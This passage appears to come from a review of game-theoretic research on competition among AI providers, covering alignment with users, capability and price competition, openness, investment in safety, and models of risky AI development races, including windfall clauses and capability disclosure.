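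A last experiment simulated the game itself for a user who picks one AI. It used two invented payoff tables and one built from MovieLens, with up to five or six providers. Each AI started with the policy that would be best for its provider without rivals, and the providers then took turns improving their policies. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, even in the worst equilibrium, and adding a second provider usually helped her a good deal.

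### Many users

A single modelled user can represent many only if they all want the same things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models users who want different things and compares two kinds of market. In the personalised market, a provider can commit to a different policy for each user, as with a chatbot that remembers its account holders. In the anonymous market, a provider must offer everyone the same policy, as with an open-weight model that anyone can download.

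The weaker condition requires each provider's utility to be a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action, and each user's utility to be close to a weighted combination of the terms that concern that user. With personalisation, every user then gets nearly what an aligned AI could offer in every equilibrium. This benchmark is slightly lower than before, because the aligned AI may use only information that all the providers in question share. Without personalisation, the same condition can leave every user with almost nothing.

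The paper proves this with an example. Two firms each want to know which of ten projects will succeed. Picking the right one is worth 1, staying out is worth 0.2, and a blind guess is worth 0.1 on average. Alder's owner has a stake in the first firm and competes with the second. The owner gets 1 if the first firm picks the right project and 2 if the second stays out. Birch's interests are the reverse.

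If Alder must give both firms the same advice, it prefers to say nothing. Silence keeps the second firm out and earns Alder 2, while revealing the right project would help both firms and earn Alder only 1. Birch reasons the same way, so both stay silent and each firm gets 0.2.

With personalisation, Alder can inform the first firm and keep the second in the dark.

| Payoffs to Alder and Birch | Birch is silent | Birch informs the second firm |
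| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder is silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alder informs the first firm | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the providers. Each provider informs the firm it favours, and both providers end up worse off than if they had stayed silent, while each firm gets 1 instead of 0.2. Collina and colleagues compare their result to Thisse and Vives's 1988 finding that competing firms can be trapped in a similar dilemma when they can charge each customer a different price.

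An anonymous market can also serve all users well under a stronger condition, that each provider's utility is close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities. Alder fails this condition because it wants the second firm to stay out. If the condition holds and one policy, such as revealing everything, is best for all users, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned AI. But adding a single user whom a provider wants to keep uninformed can ruin the advice for the existing users, who would keep their guarantee in a personalised market.

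The paper tests both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The fit for the weaker condition improved as the number of models grew, but some groups were harder to match than others, and among political groups very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest. Errors were 30–40% larger for the stronger condition. The guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that measures how little weight providers give to a user. For the worst-served political group, this factor was about 7 with the best single model and above 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two models reduced the factor sharply. Even a factor of 7, however, allows a loss of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the error is 0.05.

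### Do AI systems differ enough?

Companies that sell rival drugs have opposite biases because of what they sell. AI systems may also have biases that no provider chose, for example from training on the same data, and there is no reason to expect those biases to cancel out.

The clearest evidence of a shared bias comes from an experiment on hiring decisions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models from ten providers choose between pairs of job applicants, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training made eight of the ten less favourable to older applicants. It also made the models' decisions more alike, and the share of applicants whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. An older applicant can't count on rival models to correct each other if most of them share a bias. The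 condition could still hold if the weights fell mainly on the two models that didn't become less favourable, but then the applicant depends on one or two providers.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Spiro named overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes, but did not separate their effects. These were older models, and shared errors are a different problem from differing aims, since a mistaken forecast need not serve anybody's aims. If every provider is missing the same information, a fully aligned AI that also lacked it would make the same mistake, so the theorem could hold exactly while the user was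 confidently wrong.

Evidence on how much models from different providers differ in their values is mixed. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten frontier models made almost identical choices on 3,000 everyday dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99. Models this similar add little to the range of possible averages. However, the models' average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a small human sample, so a typical user might not need much diversity, though an unusual user would. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which looked at dilemmas on which models disagree strongly, the models' priorities tended to cluster by provider. Providers may therefore differ most on contested questions, where a user with minority views would need them to differ.

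### Few providers, and users who consult only one

Collina and colleagues give another reason to expect the condition to hold. Providers might all aim at the user's utility but err in random directions, so that their average is close to it. By their calculation, with ten possible actions and ten states, a 95% chance of getting within 0.1 requires 415 providers, far more than there are frontier developers. Better weights than a plain average could reduce the number, but the calculation also assumes that the providers' errors are independent, which the hiring and forecasting results make doubtful. With few providers, the argument is much stronger when their interests directly conflict, as the drug companies' do.

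Many people use one AI system and never compare it with others. The paper's third theorem covers users who consult only one AI, but it assumes they have evaluated all of them first. A doctor who uses whatever AI her hospital's software includes puts no pressure on Alder and is back at 60%, unless the hospital made the comparison for her. Comparing AIs is also hard because it requires knowing how well the decisions turned out, which may take years in medicine.

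Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears and that providers find the equilibrium of a very complex game. They also assume that providers commit in advance. They defend this by pointing to the cost of training a model, but expect the assumption to fit less well as AI systems become more changeable.

### Collusion

In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing only its own policy, so the theorems don't cover providers that coordinate. In the original doctor example, the companies have nothing to gain from coordinating, because their joint payoff is highest when the doctor is always right. Any agreement to mislead her would leave at least one company worse off than if both were honest, and the other would gain too little to compensate it.

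That changes if a sale is worth 4 to Alder and 1 to Birch. Weights of 1/5 and 4/5 still satisfy the condition exactly, so competition would still give the doctor the truth. But the companies now receive a total of 4 when a patient who needs B gets A, and 3 when that patient gets B. Alder could pay Birch to keep quiet and both would profit. More generally, Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Gentzkow and Kamenica that identifies conditions under which competing advisers reveal at least as much as colluding ones.

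The two providers in the personalised market would not even need payments to agree to withhold advice. Each gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both inform their favoured firm, so the agreement would benefit both at the users' expense, lowering each firm's payoff by 0.8. They might also reach this outcome without an agreement, since providers release new models repeatedly, and repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

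## Modelling competition over capabilities, price and openness

The drug companies in the last section chose how honest their AIs would be, but not how capable the AIs were or what the doctor paid for them. Frontier developers also compete by choosing what their models are good at, what to charge and how much to publish. Modellers tend to study one or two of these choices at a time, and the results can change a lot when they add another.

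### A contest over several capabilities

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers that divide their investment among capabilities such as coding and writing. Each developer has a production function, which turns its investment into a level of capability in every category. Judges then compare the developers' models in pairs. With two developers and two categories, Alder's payoff is

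*w*₁σ(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂σ(*a*₂ − *b*₂) − cost of investment

where *a* and *b* are Alder's and Birch's capabilities, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The function σ gives the chance of winning a comparison, for example by a logit rule, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The first two terms are Alder's win rate. With more rivals, the payoff uses the average win rate against all of them.

LM Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models similarly, by asking people to vote between two models' answers. Raman and colleagues use the win rate to represent how well a developer does relative to its rivals, and don't assume that developers try to top a leaderboard.

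An equilibrium in fixed investments may not exist. Suppose there is one category, and each unit of investment adds one unit of capability at a constant cost. When the developers are equally capable, a small increase in one developer's investment raises its win rate by 1/4 per unit, however much both have already invested. If a unit costs less than that, the developers keep outbidding each other, as in the all-pay contest.

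Diminishing returns can prevent this. For one category with production function *f*, they do so if −*f*″/(*f*′)² is always at least the largest value of σ″/σ′, which is 1 for the logit rule above. If investing *x* gives a capability of *A* ln(1 + *x*), the first ratio is 1/*A*, so an equilibrium exists whenever *A* is at most 1. One may also exist for larger *A*.

### Specialists and generalists

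In the paper's two-developer example, Alder gets a capability of ln(1 + *x*) from investing *x* in coding, but only a quarter as much from investing the same amount in writing. Birch has the opposite strengths. The two categories count equally, and a unit of investment costs 1/18, measured in win rate.

In equilibrium, Alder invests 1 in coding and nothing in writing, and Birch does the reverse. Each has a capability of ln 2, or 0.69, in its own category and zero in the other, so it wins two thirds of the comparisons in its own category and one third in the other. Alder can't do better by changing its investment. Its gain per unit of extra investment in a category is the category's weight times the slope of the logit rule times the slope of the production function. In coding, this is 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18, which equals the cost per unit. In writing, it is 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, half the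 cost.

Each developer wins half of all comparisons and has a payoff of 0.444, compared with 0.5 if neither invested. As in the contract example, the developers' spending cancels out, although users get better models.

Specialization lasts only if the developers' strengths differ enough. With production functions of this form, the product of Alder's advantage over Birch in coding and Birch's advantage over Alder in writing must be at least (1 + *s*₁)(1 + *s*₂), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their investments. In this example, the product is 4 × 4 = 16 and the threshold is 4.

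If both developers instead had the average productivity, 5/8, in both categories, each would invest 0.41 and reach a capability of only 0.21 in each category. A user who can switch between models for different tasks is much better off with the specialists, but a user who subscribes to only one specialist's model gets a capability of 0.69 for one kind of task and nothing for the other.

The weights also affect how much each developer invests. If coding counted for 90% of comparisons in the original example, Alder would invest 2.02 in it and win 73% of the time overall. Birch would invest nothing, because writing would count for too little and Alder would be too far ahead in coding. An evaluator can therefore discourage a developer from investing by giving little weight to what that developer does well.

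Raman and colleagues also prove that developers with identical production functions have an equilibrium in which they build models with identical capabilities. If the functions are only similar, the models' capabilities are similar too, provided that small changes in technology don't cause large changes in investment. Lasting differences in the cost of improving each capability keep the models' capabilities different.

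Developers with different technologies can still end up with similar models. In another of the paper's examples, one category has 65% of the weight, and each developer has its own way of improving it. The developers invest in different things, but one ends up with capabilities of 0.02 and 0.33 and the other with 0.02 and 0.29.

### What the leaderboard data show

The paper compares these ideas with LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations in eight categories, including coding, maths and creative writing. The ratings run from March 2024 to September 2026. To find each developer's relative strengths and weaknesses, Raman and colleagues took the ratings of its best model and subtracted the developer's overall strength and the difficulty of each category.

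They found no profile common to all developers. The average similarity between two developers' profiles was −0.048 on a scale from −1 to 1, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by shuffling developers at random within categories. Some developers resembled each other, however. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, a relative strength or weakness lasted through every quarter. The overall size of these differences grew and then shrank.

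Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Across 106 releases by 12 developers, trailing the best rival by 10 more points was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the next model. Random errors in the ratings could produce this pattern, but Raman and colleagues estimate that they would account for only about 1 point of the 4.8.

This is weak evidence that developers were responding to rivals. When the paper separated the gap into a developer's own weakness and a rival's strength, only the weakness predicted improvement. A developer without any rivals might also fix its weakest areas first, because improvement is easier there. Under a logit rule, a developer that is far behind also gains less from a given improvement than one that is level with its rivals, so catching up in the model depends heavily on diminishing returns.

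Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the 50th shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

The paper measures usage with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The data cover 408 models over 620 days from January 2025 to September 2026. Models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of the text processed. Usage also became less concentrated. The effective number of developers, which gives less weight to those with small shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks a model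 automatically.

### Capability first, price second

A win rate leaves out what customers pay. Modellers often add price as a second stage, because a developer can change its price overnight but may need months to train a better model. They solve the game backwards, first working out the prices developers would set for each combination of capabilities, and then the capabilities developers would choose, anticipating those prices.

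Suppose a million customers differ in how much they would pay for each unit of capability, with the amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100 a year. Alder and Birch each choose either a basic model with a capability of 1 or a frontier model with a capability of 2, which costs $10 million more to develop. They see each other's choice and then set prices. Serving a customer costs nothing.

If both developers choose the same capability, customers buy the cheaper model, and the developers undercut each other until the price is zero. If only Alder builds the frontier model, its best price is half the sum of $100 and Birch's price, while Birch's best price is a quarter of Alder's. Solving these together gives $57 for Alder's model and $14 for Birch's. Alder serves 57% of customers and takes in $32.7 million, and Birch serves 29% and takes in $4.1 million. Subtracting the development cost from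 revenue gives the first-stage payoffs.

| Payoffs to Alder and Birch, $ million | Birch builds basic | Birch builds frontier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder builds basic | 0, 0 | 4.1, 22.7 |
| Alder builds frontier | 22.7, 4.1 | −10, −10 |

This is a game of chicken with two pure-strategy equilibria. In each, one developer builds the frontier model and the other sells something cheaper. A cost advantage can determine which developer builds the frontier model. If it cost Birch more than $32.7 million, Birch would never build it, and in the only equilibrium Alder would.

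If a modeller leaves out the pricing stage and fixes both prices at $50, two developers with basic models would earn $12.5 million each, and two with frontier models would earn $8.75 million each after development costs. A lone frontier developer would earn $27.5 million and its rival nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers build the frontier model. The modeller would predict a race to the frontier only because the model leaves out the price war that would follow.

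The example also shows why leaderboard rank is a poor substitute for profit. Two developers that tie for first place each lose $10 million, while a developer in second place with a cheaper model makes $4.1 million.

Real price competition is usually less extreme, because customers don't regard equally capable models as identical. The lasting differences in the LM Arena data may help explain how several developers can stay near the frontier without driving prices down to cost. If so, having different strengths from competitors has a commercial value that the win rate doesn't measure.

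Costs also affect how much capability a developer wants in the first place. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, study a game in which a government first decides how much renewable power to make available for AI, and a developer then chooses a capability *x* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. Customers will pay *θx*^*λ*, and the model needs *kx*^(1+*α*) units of energy. If the amount customers will pay grows at least as fast as the energy needed, meaning that *λ* is at least 1 + *α*, a developer with one source of power either goes all the way to the frontier or builds nothing. If it grows more slowly, and energy costs *c* per unit, the developer stops at

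*x* = [*θλ*/((1 + *α*)*ck*)]^(1/(1+*α*−*λ*))

or at 1 if this is higher.

With the paper's figures for the European Union, where *λ* is 1.98 and 1 + *α* is 2.467, a developer paying $146 per megawatt-hour would choose a capability of 0.11, and one paying $65 would choose 0.585. With the figures for the United States, where *λ* is 3.46, the developer would choose the frontier capability at either price. Each estimate of *λ* rests on only three annual observations, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

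When Gui and Dai add a second developer to their model, competition reduces profit margins and makes both developers more sensitive to energy costs. In a market of moderate size, this gives them more reason to use renewable power, which is cheaper in the model. In a large enough market, both can still afford to reach the frontier using fossil power.

### How open to be

A developer also decides how openly to release its model. Releasing the weights, documentation and tools makes it easier for other companies to build on the model, but they may later use some of the same material to switch to a rival. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off over two periods in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Publishing research findings, which can slow racing, is a separate decision.

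In the first period, only Alder has a model. It sets a high or low fee and a level of openness, *η*, and an application company decides how much effort, *Q*, to put into adapting the model for its own users. More effort leads to more use. Birch arrives in the second period with an equally capable model and a low fee. The company's experience with Alder's model makes that model cheaper to adapt again, by a factor of 1 + *kQ*, where *k* is the strength of learning. Alder's published material makes Birch's model cheaper to adapt, by a factor of 1 + *η*. Alder has to match Birch's low fee in the second period to have a chance of keeping the company, which then stays if

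*kQ* ≥ *η*.

Alder solves the game backwards to compare three strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In one of their numerical examples, the company earns 5 for each unit of use, the two possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness is 1.5. With these values, their formulas give the following choices.

| Strength of learning, *k* | Alder's strategy | First fee | Openness | Second period |
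| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.192 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Company switches to Birch |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Company stays |
| 0.237 to 0.267 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Company stays |

Alder's openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. When learning is weak, keeping the company as a customer isn't worthwhile, so Alder publishes everything and charges as much as it can while it has no rival. When learning is somewhat stronger, Alder withholds material that would help the company leave. When learning is stronger still, Alder cuts its fee so that the company uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay, which lets Alder publish more again.

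A law requiring full openness can backfire for this reason. At *k* = 0.26, Alder would choose the low fee and an openness of 1.41 without the law. The law raises openness to 1.5, at which Alder loses the customer even if it keeps the fee low. Alder therefore raises the fee to 2.5, and the company's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. If the fee had stayed the same, that effort would have risen to 5.6. Effort in the second period rises from 13.6 to 14.1, but the law lowers the combined gains of both developers, the company and its users by about 3%.

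Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. In their example, it occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, and at all lower values the law either helps or makes no difference. The trap can also disappear if the company's experience is partly useful with Birch's model. Limiting Alder to two fees may exaggerate the effect, since a developer that could set any fee might raise it less. The calculation leaves out any effects of publishing on safety.

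A subsidy can cause a similar reaction. If the government pays part of the company's fee, Alder may switch from Dominate to Defend, raising its fee by more than the subsidy and publishing less.

### Who pays for safety

When one company builds on another's AI model, either can pay to make the final product safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The provider invests in safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms add their own safety training before competing for customers. Only the firms bear the losses from accidents such as bad legal advice, through fines or damaged reputation. The paper's model covers errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophes.

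If Alder's safety level is *n*, it adds *n*^*ρ* to the safety of every firm's product. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because general data suit a firm's task less well than its own data. Each firm invests until its product's total safety reaches the level at which one more unit costs as much as it saves. Alder's contribution counts towards that total, so each firm cuts its own investment by exactly as much as Alder contributes.

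Alder invests because a safer model can command a higher fee, but it captures only a share *φ* of the firms' gain, depending on its bargaining power. If the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety work themselves, Alder chooses

*n* = (*mφρλ*/*λ*ₚ)^(1/(1−*ρ*))

where *m* is the number of firms, *λ* is their cost per unit of safety investment, and *λ*ₚ is Alder's. The level that would be best for the whole industry, given how the firms respond, follows the same formula without *φ*.

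In an example with ten firms, each wants a total safety level of 20, *φ* and *ρ* are both 1/2, and all unit costs are 1. Alder chooses a level of 6.25, which gives each firm 2.5, and each firm adds 17.5. The industry would do better if Alder chose 25, which would give each firm 5, so that each added only 15. The products would be equally safe, but total spending would fall from 180 to 174. These totals exclude the model's starting safety level of 1, which costs nothing.

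In this example, a legal minimum for Alder's own model would therefore make the products safer only if it was above 400, the level at which Alder alone supplies the full 20. A minimum for the finished products would do so at any level above 20. Tsoy warns that strict rules of either kind reduce profits, so firms might stop using the model or the provider might leave the market.

The effect of a cost reduction also depends on whose costs fall. If Alder's unit cost halves, Alder invests more in safety, the firms invest less, and total safety stays at 20. If the firms' unit cost halves, and accident costs are inversely proportional to total safety, each firm wants a total of about 28 and Alder cuts its own level to 1.6. A subsidy for safety work should therefore go to the firms as long as they still do some.

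The firms may also differ in their production costs. A firm with lower costs sells more, so it has more accidents to prevent. Under the same assumption about accident costs, a firm that sells four times as much as another wants twice as much safety. A small firm may want so little safety that it relies on Alder's contribution and adds nothing, so a cost disadvantage in production can lead to a less safe product.

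Competition encourages firms to invest in safety because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. By Tsoy's formulas, ten firms selling moderately similar products would choose twice the level of safety that maximises the industry's profit. They would also slightly exceed the level that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade. That sum leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, so exceeding this level doesn't mean the products are too safe. Competition also discourages investment in safety, because adding more firms lowers each one's sales and therefore the level of safety it wants.

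Making Alder pay part of the existing accident costs would change only its fee, since it would pass the cost on to the firms. According to Tsoy, a rival provider would likewise affect fees but not safety investment. That conclusion depends on the order of moves in the suggested extension, where firms pair up with providers before the providers invest, so Alder can't win customers by being safer. It could if firms tested the models before choosing, like the users in Collina and colleagues' model who compared every AI first. A rival could also reduce safety investment. If Alder and Birch each served five of the ten firms, each would have half as many customers paying for its safety work, and the formula above would give a level of 1.6 instead of 6.25.

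## Adding a risk of disaster and what rivals know about each other

In Tsoy's model, a company that has an accident is fined or loses customers. A disaster from frontier AI could instead destroy the prize for everybody, including the winner. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which haste makes such a disaster more likely. They also asked how the danger depends on what the teams know about each other.

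### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team's capability represents how fast it could build the AI without precautions. Capabilities are random and independent, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

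Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. At µ = 1.5, that point is equal to two thirds of the highest capability a team can have.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* is enmity, which measures how much worse a team finds a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme assumption. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AIs.

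### How safe the winner is

Suppose Alder and Birch are the only teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5. In the first case, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, because organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is to build.

Both teams then choose the same *s*. If Alder lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it overtakes Birch whenever Birch was ahead by less than ε, which has a probability of ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to Alder. But Alder would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when *es*/µ = 1/2, so

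*s* = µ/(2*e*) = 0.75

and the risk of disaster is 25%. With *n* teams, the 2 becomes *n*. Whenever a formula gives a safety above 1, the team chooses 1.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. Suppose both choose a safety of *kx* for some fixed *k*. The stronger team then wins, so Alder's chance is *x*/µ. Birch's score is only 1 − *k* times its capability, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. By lowering its safety by ε, Alder overtakes rivals that are up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable. The balance is now *ekx*/((1 − *k*)µ) = *x*/µ, which gives *k* = 1/(1 + *e*), or 1/2. (With *n* teams, *k* is 1/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).) The winner is the stronger of two random teams, so its capability has the density 2*x*/µ², and its average safety is

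∫₀^1.5 (*x*/2)(2*x*/1.5²) d*x* = 0.5.

The risk is therefore 50%. Even a team with the highest possible capability, 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same level every team chose when nobody knew anything.

In the third case, both know both capabilities. Let Alder be ahead by a gap of Δ. To overtake a rival with safety *s*, Birch has to go below *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. Letting Alder win gives Birch (1 − *e*)*s*. Birch stays behind as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so Alder chooses exactly that. The gap has the density 2(µ − Δ)/µ², so the risk is

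∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × 2(1.5 − Δ)/1.5² dΔ = 0.519.

The same steps give the other rows of this table, each of which changes one number from the first row.

| Setting | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Lower enmity, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Capability matters more, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

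### Does knowing more make the race more dangerous?

According to the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The first row is consistent with this, although almost all of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability. In the second row, teams that know every team's capability are slightly safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge such cases in the body of the paper. For all values in their model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either kind of knowledge.

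The case for secrecy between rivals is strongest when capability matters a lot, as in the last row. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner takes large risks if just one rival is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. At *e* = 1 and any µ up to 1, it is equally dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's.

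The paper finds that lower enmity always reduces the risk, and halving it does so in every column. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, as the third row shows, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. A 2026 model cited by Gan also links the number of developers to risk. In that model, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

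### When luck also decides the winner

In the original model, the slightest lead in score guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead let two states compete under a logit rule. Their decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance, and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95%. As *m* grows without limit, chance stops affecting the outcome and the model becomes the two-team version of the original.

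Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding. In the first example above, the risk when nobody knows anything falls from 25% to 11% at *m* = 6, and to zero at *m* = 3. The change is especially large for two teams that know they are equally capable. They take no precautions without luck, but with it each chooses a safety of 2/(*em*). This is because each has an even chance of winning, and that chance rises with its score at a rate of *m*/4. At *e* = 1, the chosen safety is 1/3 when *m* is 6 and 2/3 when *m* is 3.

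According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that know only their own capability respond more slowly to luck, which can reverse whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous. In their calculations with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6 and safer below that. Even without luck, secrecy has no real advantage at these values of µ and enmity, since the original formulas put the risk at about 49.5% in both cases.

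In both papers, races are at least as safe when developers don't know their own capability as when each knows only its own, and enmity makes races more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities can be the most dangerous case when enmity is high and small leads are decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if luck plays a large enough part, sharing information about capabilities can reduce risk even between bitter rivals.

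Nobody has measured *m* for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify. They expect it to be low when the route to a technology is unclear and high when developers are improving something that already works. During the development of the atomic bomb, *m* went from low to high. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately when it would have a bomb, and it gave speed more weight relative to safety.

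The paper's other historical cases illustrate how information about a rival can either calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed them. Thinking it was far behind, the United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have calmed this race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, correctly showed the United States that it had a close rival, and it responded by speeding up. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because the paper offers only one example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge.

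### Choosing what to reveal

Both models take what the teams know as given. In reality, developers influence what their rivals know, and racing tends to promote secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Developers may also make their rivals learn things later, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) treats disclosure as a choice. Suppose Alder finds verifiable evidence that its new model has a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in widely used software. If Alder publishes a warning, defenders can fix the software. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so Birch may also infer from the warning that Alder may be ahead, and speed up to catch up. Alder has more to lose from Birch speeding up if it is ahead, so advanced labs keep quiet more often than others.

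In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival speeding up raises it by 4. With a moderate reward for publishing warnings, the rival speeds up after 61% of them, and the warnings still reduce risk slightly overall. With a large enough reward, the rival speeds up every time, and the warnings increase risk overall. A confidential channel to defenders helps even if it reaches fewer of them. When labs can use either channel under the moderate reward, rivals speed up after 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk is more than six times as large.

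Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if a lab publishes them only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it. Warnings have a downside for the lab, so it wouldn't publish one that made such an accident more likely. This no longer follows if warnings bring good publicity, or if they protect the lab's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

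### Sharing the winner's gains

If enmity makes races dangerous, one remedy is to make losing less bad. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI firms promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Let *d* measure how bad the firms find the donation, from 0 if they value the donated money as much as money they keep, to 1 if they find the donation as bad as a disaster. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

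*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

With *e* = 1 and *d* = 0, a promise to give away half the prize lowers enmity to 0.5. In the two-team example with µ = 1.5 and public capabilities, this reduces the risk of disaster from 52% to 30%. Each firm's expected payoff before it learns its capability rises from 0.24 to 0.53, so both would want to sign such an agreement.

The firms might sign even if they cared much less about the donations. Suppose they value donated money half as much as their own, so that *d* = 0.5, and promise to give away everything. Neither firm then cares who wins, both choose complete safety, and each gets 0.5 for certain. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join the more dangerous the race would be without the clause. They propose making the clause binding only if all competitors sign, so that no firm can gain by staying out while others commit.

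In this last example, the leader would have reason to abandon its promise whenever the gap is above 0.5, because its payoff without the clause would equal the gap. The gap is that large in 44% of races. Bova and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that firms rarely have reason to abandon the clause once they know each other's capabilities.

If the firms negotiate the clause after learning their capabilities, it can give away a smaller share of the prize. When the capability gap is 0.3, promising away 82% of the prize is enough for complete safety and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.59. When the gap is 1 or more, the leader is already completely safe and would only lose by signing. The clause may also be hard to enforce, because a firm that won the race might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

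### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Another approach is to compensate the laggard before anyone has won. Stafford and Trager's draft paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models two states that accumulate knowledge about AI over many periods. Knowledge brings immediate benefits, and any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

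Under the agreement in this model, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing. The laggard gives up its chance of winning in return for technology it doesn't have to develop, and there are fewer accidents because only one state does research.

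Agreement can fail when the gap is too large as well as when it is too small. In one of the paper's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of catching up. With a gap of three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it would stop sharing. If losing the race is much less harmful, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but no gap works because the leader always prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

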